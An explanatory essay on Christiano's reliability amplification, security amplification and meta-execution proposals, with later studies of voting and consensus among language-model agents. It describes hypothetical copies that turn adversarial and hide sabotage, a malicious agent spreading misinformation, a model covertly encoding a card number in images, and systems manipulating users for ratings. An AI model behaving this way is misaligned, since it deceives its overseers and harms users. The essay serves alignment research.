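# Paul Christiano's essays on reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution

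## What problem were the three essays written to solve?

In the autumn of 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published three connected essays, on reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution, about how to build a powerful AI system out of many copies of a weaker one. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. An assistant that is aligned in this sense can still book the wrong flight by mistake. The essays assume that people already have an aligned assistant that is trustworthy on the whole but not very clever, and they deal with what can go wrong when a great many copies of it work together.

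### Iterated amplification

Training a machine-learning system requires a way to grade what it does. A program can grade a game of Go, and a person can grade the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that no single person can grade, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. For such tasks, developers often use a substitute they can measure. If the substitute is users' satisfaction ratings, a system that pursues it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

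Christiano's alternative is iterated amplification. It starts with an overseer, the person (or a system acting for that person) whose judgement the AI learns from. People trust the overseer, but the overseer is slow and cannot answer very hard questions alone, so several copies of the model in training help. In an example that Christiano and colleagues use, the question is what the largest risks are in carrying out a hundred-page design document. The overseer might ask one copy which components the design depends on, ask other copies what happens if each component fails, and combine the replies into an answer. This step, which Christiano calls capability amplification, turns many copies of a fast, weak agent into a slower and more capable one. An agent here is any person or AI system that receives messages and answers or acts.

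The next step is distillation, in which developers train a fast model to give the group's answers directly, because consulting the whole group for every question would take too many resources. The improved model then takes over the role of the overseer's helpers, the group's answers get better, and the model learns from those in turn. At first the model answers at random and the overseer does all the work. The model learns the simplest answers first, then answers the overseer can build from them, and so on. At each stage, the group only has to be modestly better than the model on its own. The standard for a good answer comes only from how the overseer splits questions and combines replies.

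Christiano calls the ideal that this training approaches HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person receives a question and may put smaller questions to copies of HCH, each of which is also a person who may consult further copies. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree runs six levels down, the bottom level has a million people. Nobody could run such a tree, but the hope is that a model can learn to answer roughly as the whole tree would.

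Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A short hand-written program acted as the overseer. The model learned almost as fast as a comparison model that saw the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of solved problems. This is decent evidence that a model can learn stably from a target that keeps changing, but not evidence about the dangers in the three essays, because a hand-written program doesn't make occasional mistakes as a person does and can't be manipulated. The paper acknowledges that the experiments also leave open whether people can split real questions usefully. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as being in its very early stages.

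In February 2016, Christiano set out ALBA, an explicit proposal for training an aligned reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trial and reward). The three essays were meant to supply parts that ALBA lacked. He also wrote ALBA as a program, with stand-ins for AI that did not exist yet, to specify exactly how the parts would fit together. According to the notes to his *alba* code, the system had "deal-breaking problems", and anyone who ran it with powerful AI would not get an aligned result. He kept a list of the faults in the code, and when he added a first version of reliability amplification, he moved one item from the faults that "will fail" to those that need improvement.

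### How combining copies multiplies failures

The plan has the form of a proof by induction. The base case is that the overseer is aligned. If a group of aligned agents is itself aligned, and if distillation preserves that alignment in the model, then each successive model is aligned too, however capable the models become. Christiano's three essays are about the first of these conditions.

The trouble is that no real agent is aligned all the time. Suppose each decision goes bad with probability 1%, the group makes ten decisions to produce one answer, and a single bad decision spoils the answer. If the failures are independent, the answer is bad with probability

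1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Christiano rounds this to 10%, which is also the highest the figure could go, in the case where no two decisions ever fail together.

One such step might be tolerable. But iterated amplification trains the next model on the group's answers, and a model that imitates a group with a 9.6% failure rate will, at best, fail about as often. Ten copies of the new model then produce a bad answer 1 − 0.99^100 of the time, or 63%. One more round takes the figure above 99.99%. In general, with ten decisions per round and an initial failure rate ε, the rate after k rounds is 1 − (1 − ε)^(10^k), which is close to 10^k × ε when that product is small. Starting with a much better agent does little more than delay this. An agent that fails once in a million decisions reaches the same 63% after six rounds.

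The harshest assumption in this calculation is that one bad decision ruins everything. That looks like a reasonable starting point for the case Christiano has in mind, in which a copy has stopped trying to help and may be working against the others. Such a copy would choose when to act and hide what it had done. The assumption seems too pessimistic for the less serious case of honest mistakes, since people who work together catch a good share of each other's errors.

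The need for reliability amplification also depends on how the model learns. A model that imitates the overseer copies the overseer's lapses at the rate they occur. A model that learns by reward is less affected by them. If it tries to maximise the overseer's approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer goes wrong 1% of the time, the average score of any action shifts by at most 0.01, so a disastrous action still scores very low and a good learner still avoids it. Christiano therefore regards reliability amplification as necessary for the versions of ALBA that rely on imitation, and as partly built in where the model learns purely from approval. He expects some need for it even there, because no real learner maximises its reward perfectly, and any remaining chance of a bad decision would be multiplied in the next round.

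### Chance failures and attacks

Engineers have long known how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating a computation several times and comparing the results. Whether this works for a group of agents depends on why the agents fail. In a 2018 follow-up essay, Christiano explained why the cause matters, using copies of himself as an example.

Christiano expects a group of such copies to be corrigible, meaning that each would cooperate with the people in charge by being honest, accepting correction and not undermining their control. But he supposes that on one day in a million he might have an urge to watch the world burn. If ten copies had such bad days independently, two or more would have one together on about one day in 22 billion, so on nearly every bad day nine sound copies could restrain the tenth. His stated aim is for the group to fail on one day in a billion, so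 the nine could occasionally fail to restrain the tenth and the group would still meet that aim.

If an argument can persuade an agent to sabotage its work, it will also persuade ten copies of that agent. Christiano calls this an attack, meaning an input that makes an agent behave badly consistently rather than occasionally by chance. Taking a majority vote among copies doesn't help against an attack, and can make things worse. If three copies fail independently and each goes wrong 1% of the time on a given input, the majority goes wrong about 0.03% of the time. If each goes wrong 90% of the time, the majority goes wrong about 97% of the time. Voting makes failure less likely when each copy fails less than half the time, but more likely when each fails more often than that.

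An ordinary test can easily miss the difference between random failures and consistent failures on particular questions. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every question would score about 99% on a random sample, and so would an agent that always fails on 1% of questions and never fails on the rest. A vote among copies would eliminate almost all of the first agent's failures but none of the second's.

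A system can also exploit weak points in human judgement without anyone intending it to. In the security essay, Christiano lists trickery, threats and bugs in the software that collects people's judgements as things that could make a careful person respond surprisingly badly. He expects there are many more, since complicated systems usually have many weak points. A model that imitates a person well will go wrong on the same inputs as the person. Training a model to win approval may be more dangerous, because training then searches for whatever gets a high score, and that could include responses that score well only because human judgement fails on them.

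Christiano measures chance failures by how often they happen, but he prefers to measure vulnerability to attack by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent fail. Such inputs may well exist for any agent, but if finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will come across it in practice.

### Three essays for one large claim

Reliability amplification is the problem of combining agents that each have a small chance of failing at random into a system that fails less often. Christiano's candidate solution has three agents confer and vote. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a system whose failure-causing inputs are harder to find. Meta-execution is a procedure rather than a third problem. It carries out a decision by splitting it into questions so small that no copy of the agent sees the whole decision, and Christiano hoped it would provide both security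 and greater capability.

Christiano treated reliability and security as separate problems from capability, rather than asking for one way of combining agents that makes them more capable and never less safe. He separated reliability because a method of capability amplification that loses no reliability would be strictly harder to design than a separate method for restoring it. He says the case for separating security is less obvious. Read broadly, "capability" includes the ability to withstand attacks, and he expected a single mechanism to deliver both capability and security, whereas reliability probably needed something completely different. He separated security anyway because it might be possible where the rest of capability amplification was not, or vice versa, and because it might call for a different style of analysis. Several weak claims are also more useful to test than one strong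 claim, because a researcher can find out which of them fails.

The drawback is that the pieces have to be put back together. Christiano concedes that someone who had established every weaker claim might still need a completely new proof for the strong one. This is a real concern here because improving one part can worsen another. Agents that spend time checking one another have less time for the question they were given, so greater reliability reduces their capability somewhat.

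Some dangers fall outside all three essays. Security amplification is meant to remove weaknesses that a model inherits from its human overseer. It doesn't remove weaknesses that the learning process introduces, or protect the overseer from the model being trained. Christiano treats these as separate problems, and distillation depends on solving them.

The reliability essay appeared on 20 October 2016 and the security essay on 26 October. The meta-execution essay was out by 29 November, when Christiano posted a round-up, *My recent posts* (2016), to the forum LessWrong. He listed all three essays there as building blocks of ALBA. He called meta-execution his leading contender for both security and capability amplification, and added that it was "totally unclear how well it can work".

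Christiano republished the essays in early 2019 in his sequence *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a collection of essays by him and a few others that had begun to appear on the AI Alignment Forum the previous October. The fourth part of the sequence, "What needs doing", describes the scheme's black boxes, the components that it needs but that nobody yet knew how to build. Capability amplification is one of them. The fifth part, "Possible approaches", which includes all three essays, breaks some of those problems down further and suggests ways to attack them. In a note added to the republished security essay, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

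## Can several mostly reliable agents be combined into a more reliable one?

Christiano's reliability essay describes an unreliable agent as a probability distribution A over policies, where a policy specifies how an agent responds to its inputs. A is ε-close to benign if some distribution made up only of benign policies lies within total variation distance ε of it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Christiano treats A as yielding an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial policy, which may do anything, with probability ε. Reliability amplification has to turn A into a distribution that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ far smaller than ε. Capability matters because an agent that refused every request would be perfectly reliable. The procedure may use any number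 of copies of A within some time limit, such as a day.

Under this definition, a policy is benign only if it is benign on every input. Whether an agent is benign is therefore settled when it is randomly drawn, before it is asked anything.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's candidate scheme draws three agents from A and lets them talk for a while. Each agent then proposes an action. Once all three proposals are in, each agent approves as many of them as it likes. The scheme picks the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

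Suppose ε is 1%. Exactly one of the three agents is bad with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.99², or 2.94%, and two or more are bad with probability 0.03%. The scheme has no defence against two bad agents, but Christiano sets that case aside because it is so rare. The group's failure rate therefore depends mostly on how often it picks the bad proposal when one agent is bad. If the two sound agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, it does so a third of the time, and its overall failure rate is about 1%, the same as a single agent's. If discussion halves the bad proposal's chance, from one in three to one in six, the group fails about 0.52% of the time (2.94%/6 + 0.03%).

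The group does far better if sound agents recognise each other's proposals. When two agents are sound and one is bad, the sound agents approve each other's proposals and reject the bad one. Each sound proposal then gets at least two approvals, and the bad proposal gets at most one, from the agent that made it. The group therefore fails only when two or more agents are bad.

The procedure can also run again, with three groups in place of three agents. How well the sound agents spot a bad proposal matters much more than how many agents there are. With perfect recognition, two rounds and nine agents bring a 1% failure rate below one in a million. If discussion only halves the bad proposal's chance in each round, the same result takes fourteen rounds and almost five million agents.

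Christiano hoped, but did not prove, that aligned agents would do better than chance at this. Several later experiments on groups of language models bear on his essay's assumptions, though nobody designed them to test it. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared five agents that voted immediately with five that discussed the question first. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72% across seven benchmarks and an immediate vote scored 77%. When every agent saw all the others' answers, two rounds of debate gave 74% and five rounds gave 71%. The paper explains this with a theoretical model in which agents treat every answer they hear as evidence, whether it is right or wrong, so an agent's expected confidence in the correct answer never changes. Discussion helps only if good arguments persuade more than bad ones, and the debates improved when the researchers gave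 correct answers more influence.

None of those agents was trying to mislead the others. In a stress test in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), one malicious agent received false information about a news article, while the other agents each held part of the truth. Misinformation reached 58.9% of the group's final outputs, although the model, GPT-4.1, spotted every falsehood when it had the whole article. This counts against the hope that conversation alone exposes a bad agent. The test is harsher than Christiano's case in one respect, because his three copies would all start with the same information.

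### Do the agents fail independently?

When Christiano republished the essay in 2019, a reader asked what would cause the agents to fail. If particular inputs cause the failures, voting makes things worse on those inputs. But if the agents see only inputs too small to corrupt them, it is unclear why they would ever fail. Another reader doubted that combining three identical agents could be useful at all.

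The objection has force, and the answer depends on where the randomness comes from. A model that samples its words at random might very occasionally produce a bad decision, and a second sample would then be a useful check on the first. But if ε is the chance that training went wrong, three copies of one trained model are either all sound or all bad, so voting among them doesn't help. The group would need three separately trained models.

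Ordinary mistakes differ from lapses of motive. In a 2018 exchange with a critic of iterated amplification, Christiano said he expected imperfect imitations of people to make plenty of mistakes, but he aimed to keep their being less clever from making the system misaligned. The critic mainly worried that a system built from aligned agents might not itself be aligned, and better error correction would not settle that question.

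For mistakes, at least, researchers can measure independence. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When one model voted repeatedly with random sampling switched on, its errors were nearly the same each time. The median correlation was 1.00, and taking a majority of three gained almost nothing. Between openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. In a simplified model with equally accurate voters, Li and Hai show that even an infinitely large majority keeps an error rate of

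Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there however many voters join.

Combining different models helps, but less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored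 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rough formula for how much correlated errors weaken a vote. N voters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight voters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6. Telling the voters to use different strategies on competition mathematics didn't solve this problem.

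All these errors depend on the question, so Christiano would not expect reliability amplification to remove them. But they show that asking the same model again can be a very weak check. None of these studies measured rare lapses of motive, so they don't show whether such lapses also occur in several copies at once.

### One right answer or many

Fault-tolerant computers rely on a computation having one correct result. Running it three times and taking a majority vote takes three times the computation and cuts the error rate from ε to roughly ε², because all the correct runs give the same result.

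Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well this can work with a language model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system put the same small question to gpt-4.1-mini repeatedly until one answer led every other by three votes. If each answer is right with probability p and has a single rival, a required lead of k votes selects the right one with probability

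1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole task is about 0.1%. The system made every move correctly.

This is strong evidence that redundancy can stop errors from accumulating over a very long task, and resampling a single model was enough. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never erred on the same move. Li and Hai's near-identical errors probably reflect a different kind of task, since misjudgements about whether a claim is true tend to recur across attempts, unlike slips in following clear instructions. Some moves were still unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

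The puzzle is also well suited to voting because the researchers supplied the strategy, each position had one correct move, and no agent was trying to cheat. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds the same structure in its theory of error correction but excludes open debate, where a message can be persuasive and wrong.

Most of the decisions Christiano cares about have many acceptable answers. In his example, A picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, so three copies of A will give three different answers about 97% of the time. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, comparing the answers doesn't reveal which is bad, and voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

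Long tasks make agreement harder. Suppose three agents have to write a large program and each has its own design in mind. Once the group adopts one agent's first step, only that agent knows the plan behind it, and if that agent later fails, the other two can't continue. Christiano's scheme therefore requires the agents to build a shared "consensus" state, a plan that any of them could continue. He would accept pairs of agents sharing a plan, if the third could judge between them after a failure. The Hanoi system avoided the problem because every agent received the strategy and the positions of the disks in writing.

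Groups of small language models have struggled to reach even trivial agreements. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. With no bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models reached valid agreement in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so more capable systems may do better. When bad agents were added, the groups mostly failed to agree and rarely settled on a corrupted value. For Christiano's purposes, failing to agree is better than agreeing on a corrupted value, because a stalled group loses capability but does no harm.

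A fixed rule can help agents agree when conversation doesn't. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had each sound agent ignore the highest and lowest few proposals it received. In one setting with two bad agents, agreement rose from one trial in ten to all ten. The rule worked because the proposals were numbers, which have an order, and the bad agents proposed extreme values. Designs for a program have no such order, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler opponent could propose values in the middle.

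Similar agents also agree more easily. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models often matched or beat people at choosing the same option without communicating, though they did worse where the obvious choice depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less. Choosing similar agents makes consensus easier but their errors less independent.

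### Agreement without conversation

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids negotiation by using the probabilities that models assign to possible answers. In an example with three models, at least two are safe, but nobody knows which two. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then calculates the probability that each model would give that answer, and accepts the answer with probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities divided by the average of all three. It never accepts an answer that only one model could give. After R rejected answers, the algorithm declines to respond.

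Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the two safest models. In Christiano's lottery, this is close to the best case. If the draw contains one bad model, the two safe ones limit the risk. The scheme loses its protection only when two or more are bad, which happens 0.03% of the time at ε = 1%.

The method requires the safe models to overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same answers. Two safe models that each spread their choices evenly over the 99 good answers overlap completely. If each always gives a different answer, they don't overlap at all, and the algorithm never answers. With an overlap of 0.2, it declines with probability at most 0.9^R. Getting that bound below 1% takes R = 44, and the algorithm's risk is then guaranteed only to be at most 44 times the safe models' average. For long texts the overlap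 may be tiny. The method also can't lower a risk that all the models share. If every model gives the bad answer 1% of the time, the algorithm does too, so it doesn't overcome Christiano's impossibility example.

In a small trial with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but the algorithm never returned one. It declined 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and none at R = 4. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a successor that declines less often because it sometimes returns a stored candidate after the last rejection.

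Declining to answer is a weaker safeguard when models share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models that answered only when unanimous. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the panel answered 85% of the questions and got 99.5% of those right. On the science benchmark GPQA, only 76.9% of its unanimous answers were right. The guarantee for consensus sampling also covers only one answer at a time, and the risk builds up over repeated calls, which is a serious limit for a scheme that makes a great many calls.

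### What reliability costs

A bad agent can do harm even if its own proposal doesn't win. When two sound agents approve each other's proposals, the proposals tie, and the bad agent's approval decides between them. If the bad agent is no cleverer than the others, they can respond by favouring the better proposal, but a much cleverer one could steer the group towards a proposal with a flaw that the others can't see. At ε = 1%, 2.97% of groups of three contain at least one bad agent, so if a bad agent always determined the outcome, the group would fail about three times as often as one agent alone. Christiano therefore assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. Copies of one model should meet this condition fairly well, but a mixture of models chosen for their independent errors may not.

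Deliberation also takes up thinking time, and Christiano wasn't sure that anything could make up for the loss.

The whole scheme thus alternates two steps that pull against each other. Capability amplification raises capability by an amount Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ. Some mixture of the two improves both if

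Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to regain one. Suppose capability amplification adds 5 points and makes failure ten times as likely, as in the ten-decision calculation, while a vote halves the failure rate and lowers capability by 1 point. With base-10 logarithms, the left side is 5 and the right side is about 3.3. One round of capability amplification and four votes then raise capability by 1 point and reduce the failure rate to 10/16 of its old value. If each vote lowers capability by 2 points instead, the right side is about 6.6, and no mixture of the two steps improves both capability and reliability.

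If a vote cuts failure from ε to about 3ε², R is about 1/(3ε), which grows as ε shrinks. Suppose two rounds of capability amplification are enough to recover the capability lost in one vote, and together multiply failures by 100. Starting from a failure rate of 0.1%, the vote lowers the rate to 0.0003% and the two rounds raise it to 0.03%, a net improvement. The same sequence lowers any starting rate below 1 in 300. If the vote only halved failures, the rate would go from 0.1% to 0.05% and then to about 5%. Starting from a smaller ε would not help, since the rate would still rise about fiftyfold.

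Christiano thought a constant-factor improvement was more likely, because sound agents will sometimes fail to agree or to notice a bad proposal, but he hoped the factor would be large. Voting also cannot reduce the failure rate below a minimum set by the reliability of the human overseer and the learning process. He considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain, and added that the combined procedure must use few enough resources to be practical in training.

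Nobody has measured all four quantities for a real system, and they could change as the agents improve. For honest mistakes, estimates of R alone range from barely above 1, when Li and Hai had a single model repeat its judgements, to about a million, which Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives for one move in the Tower of Hanoi.

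## How does meta-execution split up a decision, and why might that stop attacks?

A vote among copies of an agent can't stop an argument that persuades every copy. Christiano proposes keeping any one copy from seeing the whole argument. In meta-execution, many copies carry out the decision-making step by step, each answering some version of "what should happen next?", instead of one agent being asked to make the decision directly.

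### Messages and pointers

Agents in meta-execution work on messages, which consist of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. Pointers appear in the text as labels such as [red]. An agent that reads "the list with first item [red] and remaining items [blue]" knows there is a list but sees none of the items until it opens a pointer. The messages behind the pointers can contain pointers too, so a short sentence can represent something as long as a book.

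The process starts when the first copy receives the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The state is whatever the agent remembers. [red] and [blue] are pointers, so the copy sees the question but not the state or the input. It can open a pointer and read what is there, create a new agent, send an agent a message and read the answer, or finish by composing a reply. A reply goes back to whoever asked the question. The first copy's reply determines what the whole system does and what it will remember.

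In HCH, a person reads the question and then splits it, whereas in meta-execution the first copy reads only a question about the question. Christiano calls this a level of indirection. Liam Donovan, a reader who found this part confusing, guessed that the indirection mainly provides the security and the rest of the design mainly provides the capability. That seems reasonable, because the indirection puts the input behind a pointer from the start.

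The final reply may itself be full of pointers, so the system has to convert it into ordinary text. It asks for the first character of the output, then for the rest of the output, and repeats. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numerical code, which it can find by asking whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd, then halving and repeating. The whole conversion can therefore be reduced to yes/no questions. If an agent answers one of those with anything other than "yes" or "no", the system asks again.

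A budget keeps the process from running forever. The first agent might start with a billion operations. Viewing something or sending a message uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must give part of its budget to the agent that answers. The answering agent can return what it doesn't use. An agent that runs out has to reply at once, though its reply may be a request for more resources.

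### Why no agent alters anything

No operation changes an existing message or agent. An agent that asks for the list [purple] to be sorted gets back a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] doesn't change. Likewise, if someone asks agent A a question, the system keeps the original A, which has no memory of the exchange, and adds a second version that remembers it. Either version can take the next question.

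Programmers call this style functional. Christiano prefers it because an agent that alters shared data has to know what every other agent is using the data for. Suppose one agent sorts a list of events alphabetically while another relies on the list being in date order. Each does its own task correctly, but the result is wrong. To prevent this, the agents would need shared rules about who may change what, and people would have to build those rules into the first agent. If the data never changes, an agent only has to judge what would be an accurate and helpful answer to its question.

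This is a good argument for simplicity, and Christiano said he saw no comparably simple alternative. But it doesn't show that combining many accurate and helpful answers produces an aligned decision.

### An illustration with four numbers

Suppose the task is to find the smallest number in the list 7, 3, 9, 5. The first agent opens the list and reads "a list with first item [a] and remaining items [b]". It asks a second agent for the smallest item in [b] and gets back a pointer, [c]. It then asks a third agent whether [a] or [c] is smaller, and returns the answer. The second agent handles its three-item list the same way, and the splitting continues until a list has only one item.

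The agents that organise the work see no numbers, and each agent that compares items sees only two of the four. One compares 9 with 5, another compares 3 with 5, and the last compares 7 with 3.

Suppose an attacker replaces the 9 with a text that corrupts anyone who reads it. The first comparing agent reads the text, becomes corrupted, and reports the text as the smallest item. The second comparing agent then has to open it, and so does the third, so one bad item reaches every agent that reads items. William Saunders (2018) wrote more generally, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, that the first corrupted agent can try to spread the attack to the others, and that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one of them becomes corrupted.

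Splitting the list therefore doesn't prevent an attack if a single item is big enough to carry one. Meta-execution must also split the comparison, for instance into questions about one digit at a time, so that no agent reads enough of the text to be harmed by it.

### Why security has to multiply

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, where behaving badly means something like failing to do even roughly what people want. There is no single measure of this difficulty, since an attack might be hard to think of but quick to test. He therefore asks only that security amplification substantially increase some reasonable measure of it.

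Christiano wants each round of amplification and training to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find an input that defeats the original agent. If each round adds another 1,000, the attacker needs 21,000 after twenty rounds, which someone with a computer could try in an afternoon. If each round instead doubles the number, it reaches about a billion. Developers can run only a limited number of rounds, so adding a fixed amount each time would never make attacks hard enough.

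The starting agent must already be fairly secure. If random inputs often make it fail, Christiano expects security amplification to be impossible. He thinks people are secure enough, since other people can't reliably exploit a careful person.

His central argument is that what most of the agents in meta-execution read depends on both the input, which the attacker controls, and the agents' own decisions about how to split it up and what to write to each other. The agents try to avoid writing anything they couldn't handle safely. An attacker who could defeat one agent by showing it the right text now has to find an input that leads the agents to write that text themselves, despite their efforts to avoid it. Some agents do read pieces of the input directly, so those pieces have to be small enough to be harmless.

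This makes it plausible that attacks get harder. It doesn't establish that they get harder by a constant factor, and Christiano didn't claim it did. An attacker with a copy of the agent could also test inputs in advance until one led to a harmful message. The protection that agents get from their own work depends on how well an attacker can predict that work.

### A magic phrase

Christiano tested the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In the simplest, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, it fails if it even thinks of the phrase, so "not playing so…" is also dangerous because the agent might guess the ending.

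A clever enough system might discover the weakness and guard against it, but Christiano doesn't count that as a solution. The method has to remove weaknesses that nobody has identified, including ones that only an attacker smarter than the defenders could find.

Under meta-execution, no agent needs to read the whole sentence for the system to understand that someone isn't playing solitaire. A separate agent sees each word and can answer questions about it. Other agents assemble the meaning from pointers: the sentence asserts that [x] has property [y], where [y] means lacking property [z], and [z] means currently performing action [w].

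The agents also write messages, however, and an attacker could try to steer them into writing the phrase. Christiano's defence is for the agents to vary their wording at random, so that nobody can force a particular unusual phrase with high probability. The amount of variation needed depends on the length of the computation. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to express the phrase's exact meaning, and the agent picks each of the three words at random from four equally good alternatives. The phrase then has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing. If the attacker can bring about a hundred such sentences, it appears at least once with probability 79%. At that rate, voting among several runs would make things worse, because most runs would contain the phrase. The phrase has to be much rarer before reliability amplification can deal with the remaining failures.

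The reply also assumes that the weakness lies in the exact words. If the idea itself caused the failure, an agent that understood the assembled meaning would fail too. If the phrase that caused the failure were as common as "one more", Christiano would give up on the agent as too insecure to start with.

Splitting every sentence into words would seem to take far too much work, so Christiano proposes doing it over several rounds. In one round, the agents split a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. A later round makes reading sentences safer by splitting them into words.

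### An argument that is too convincing

The next case is more serious because it concerns the job a powerful AI system would most need to do well. Hearing arguments from other people may generally make people's beliefs more accurate, but some arguments from something much more intelligent might persuade a person of almost anything.

Handling individual words carefully doesn't help here, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument, so the judging itself has to be split up. An agent would decide how to handle the question "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" without opening all three pointers, rather than reading the whole argument and seeing whether it feels valid. Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than a direct appeal to intuition, and that these would be more accurate. He considered this largely an empirical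 question that researchers could test with people long before powerful AI existed.

Christiano considers an argument unreasonably convincing if the person it persuaded would not think it should have, once they fully understood how it did so. Suppose a bad argument convinces an agent, which then reviews an outline of its own reasoning and still approves. The fault could lie in a single step, which another round can split further, or the agent could have been wrong to approve the outline.

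The agent's reviews can be mistaken, and an attacker might exploit this with an argument that convinces the agent, convinces it again when it reviews how it was convinced, and so on at every level of review. If such an argument exists, further rounds of security amplification never make an attack harder than finding that argument. Christiano calls this an obstruction, meaning a weakness that the method doesn't make significantly harder to exploit.

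Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument which survived every review should count as unreasonable. That is too generous, because all the reviewers are copies of the same agent, so a false assumption they share could pass at every level. Li and Hai's finding that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it judges the same question again gives this concern some support, although their models weren't reviewing an outline of their reasoning. Christiano considered a mundane failure more likely, in which the agents can't judge arguments in pieces at all and have to go back to reading them whole.

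### An intuition that can't be broken down

Splitting has to stop somewhere. A person might immediately answer a question that takes twenty seconds to ask, but be unable to explain where the answer came from. Most such intuitions may be sound, but a few could be badly unreliable. Christiano's example is someone who panics when considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could arrange a problem so that the outcome depends entirely on an intuition of that kind.

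The agents can't look inside the intuition, but they can change how they use it. They can ask the question in many randomly varied forms, which guards against a flaw in one wording. They can examine the question in outline for signs that intuition will be unreliable. They can also compare the answers to similar questions and treat a strong reaction as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment convinces one agent that some action is extraordinarily important, the others can weigh that conclusion rather than simply act on it. Because agents never change, each variation can go to a copy that hasn't seen the earlier ones and so isn't still upset by them.

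These measures work if the bad intuition is isolated and the intuitions around it are sound. If people misjudge a whole class of questions, they will give the same wrong answer to all the varied versions, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Christiano replies, as he did about arguments, that it isn't clear why one should call something a vulnerability if it survives all these tests. This reply makes the claim harder to refute, because failures that the method can't catch tend not to count as failures.

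### "On its own can't work"

Christiano set aside the weaknesses that training introduces, and he accepted that security amplification can't help if the model can't learn a secure policy. He was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the agents aligned, and he expected that even if it did work, it would be hard to tell whether it had improved security. His experiments with meta-execution, during a programming project called dwimmer, had made him significantly more optimistic. As a further test, he suggested picking a simple idea and seeing whether a person acting as the agent could make decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone designed the inputs to bring it up.

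Even so, by 2019 he had concluded that meta-execution "on its own can't work". *Universality and security amplification* (2018) describes two difficulties that may explain the change: some human abilities can't be split into pieces, and a group can behave badly even when every member is cooperative.

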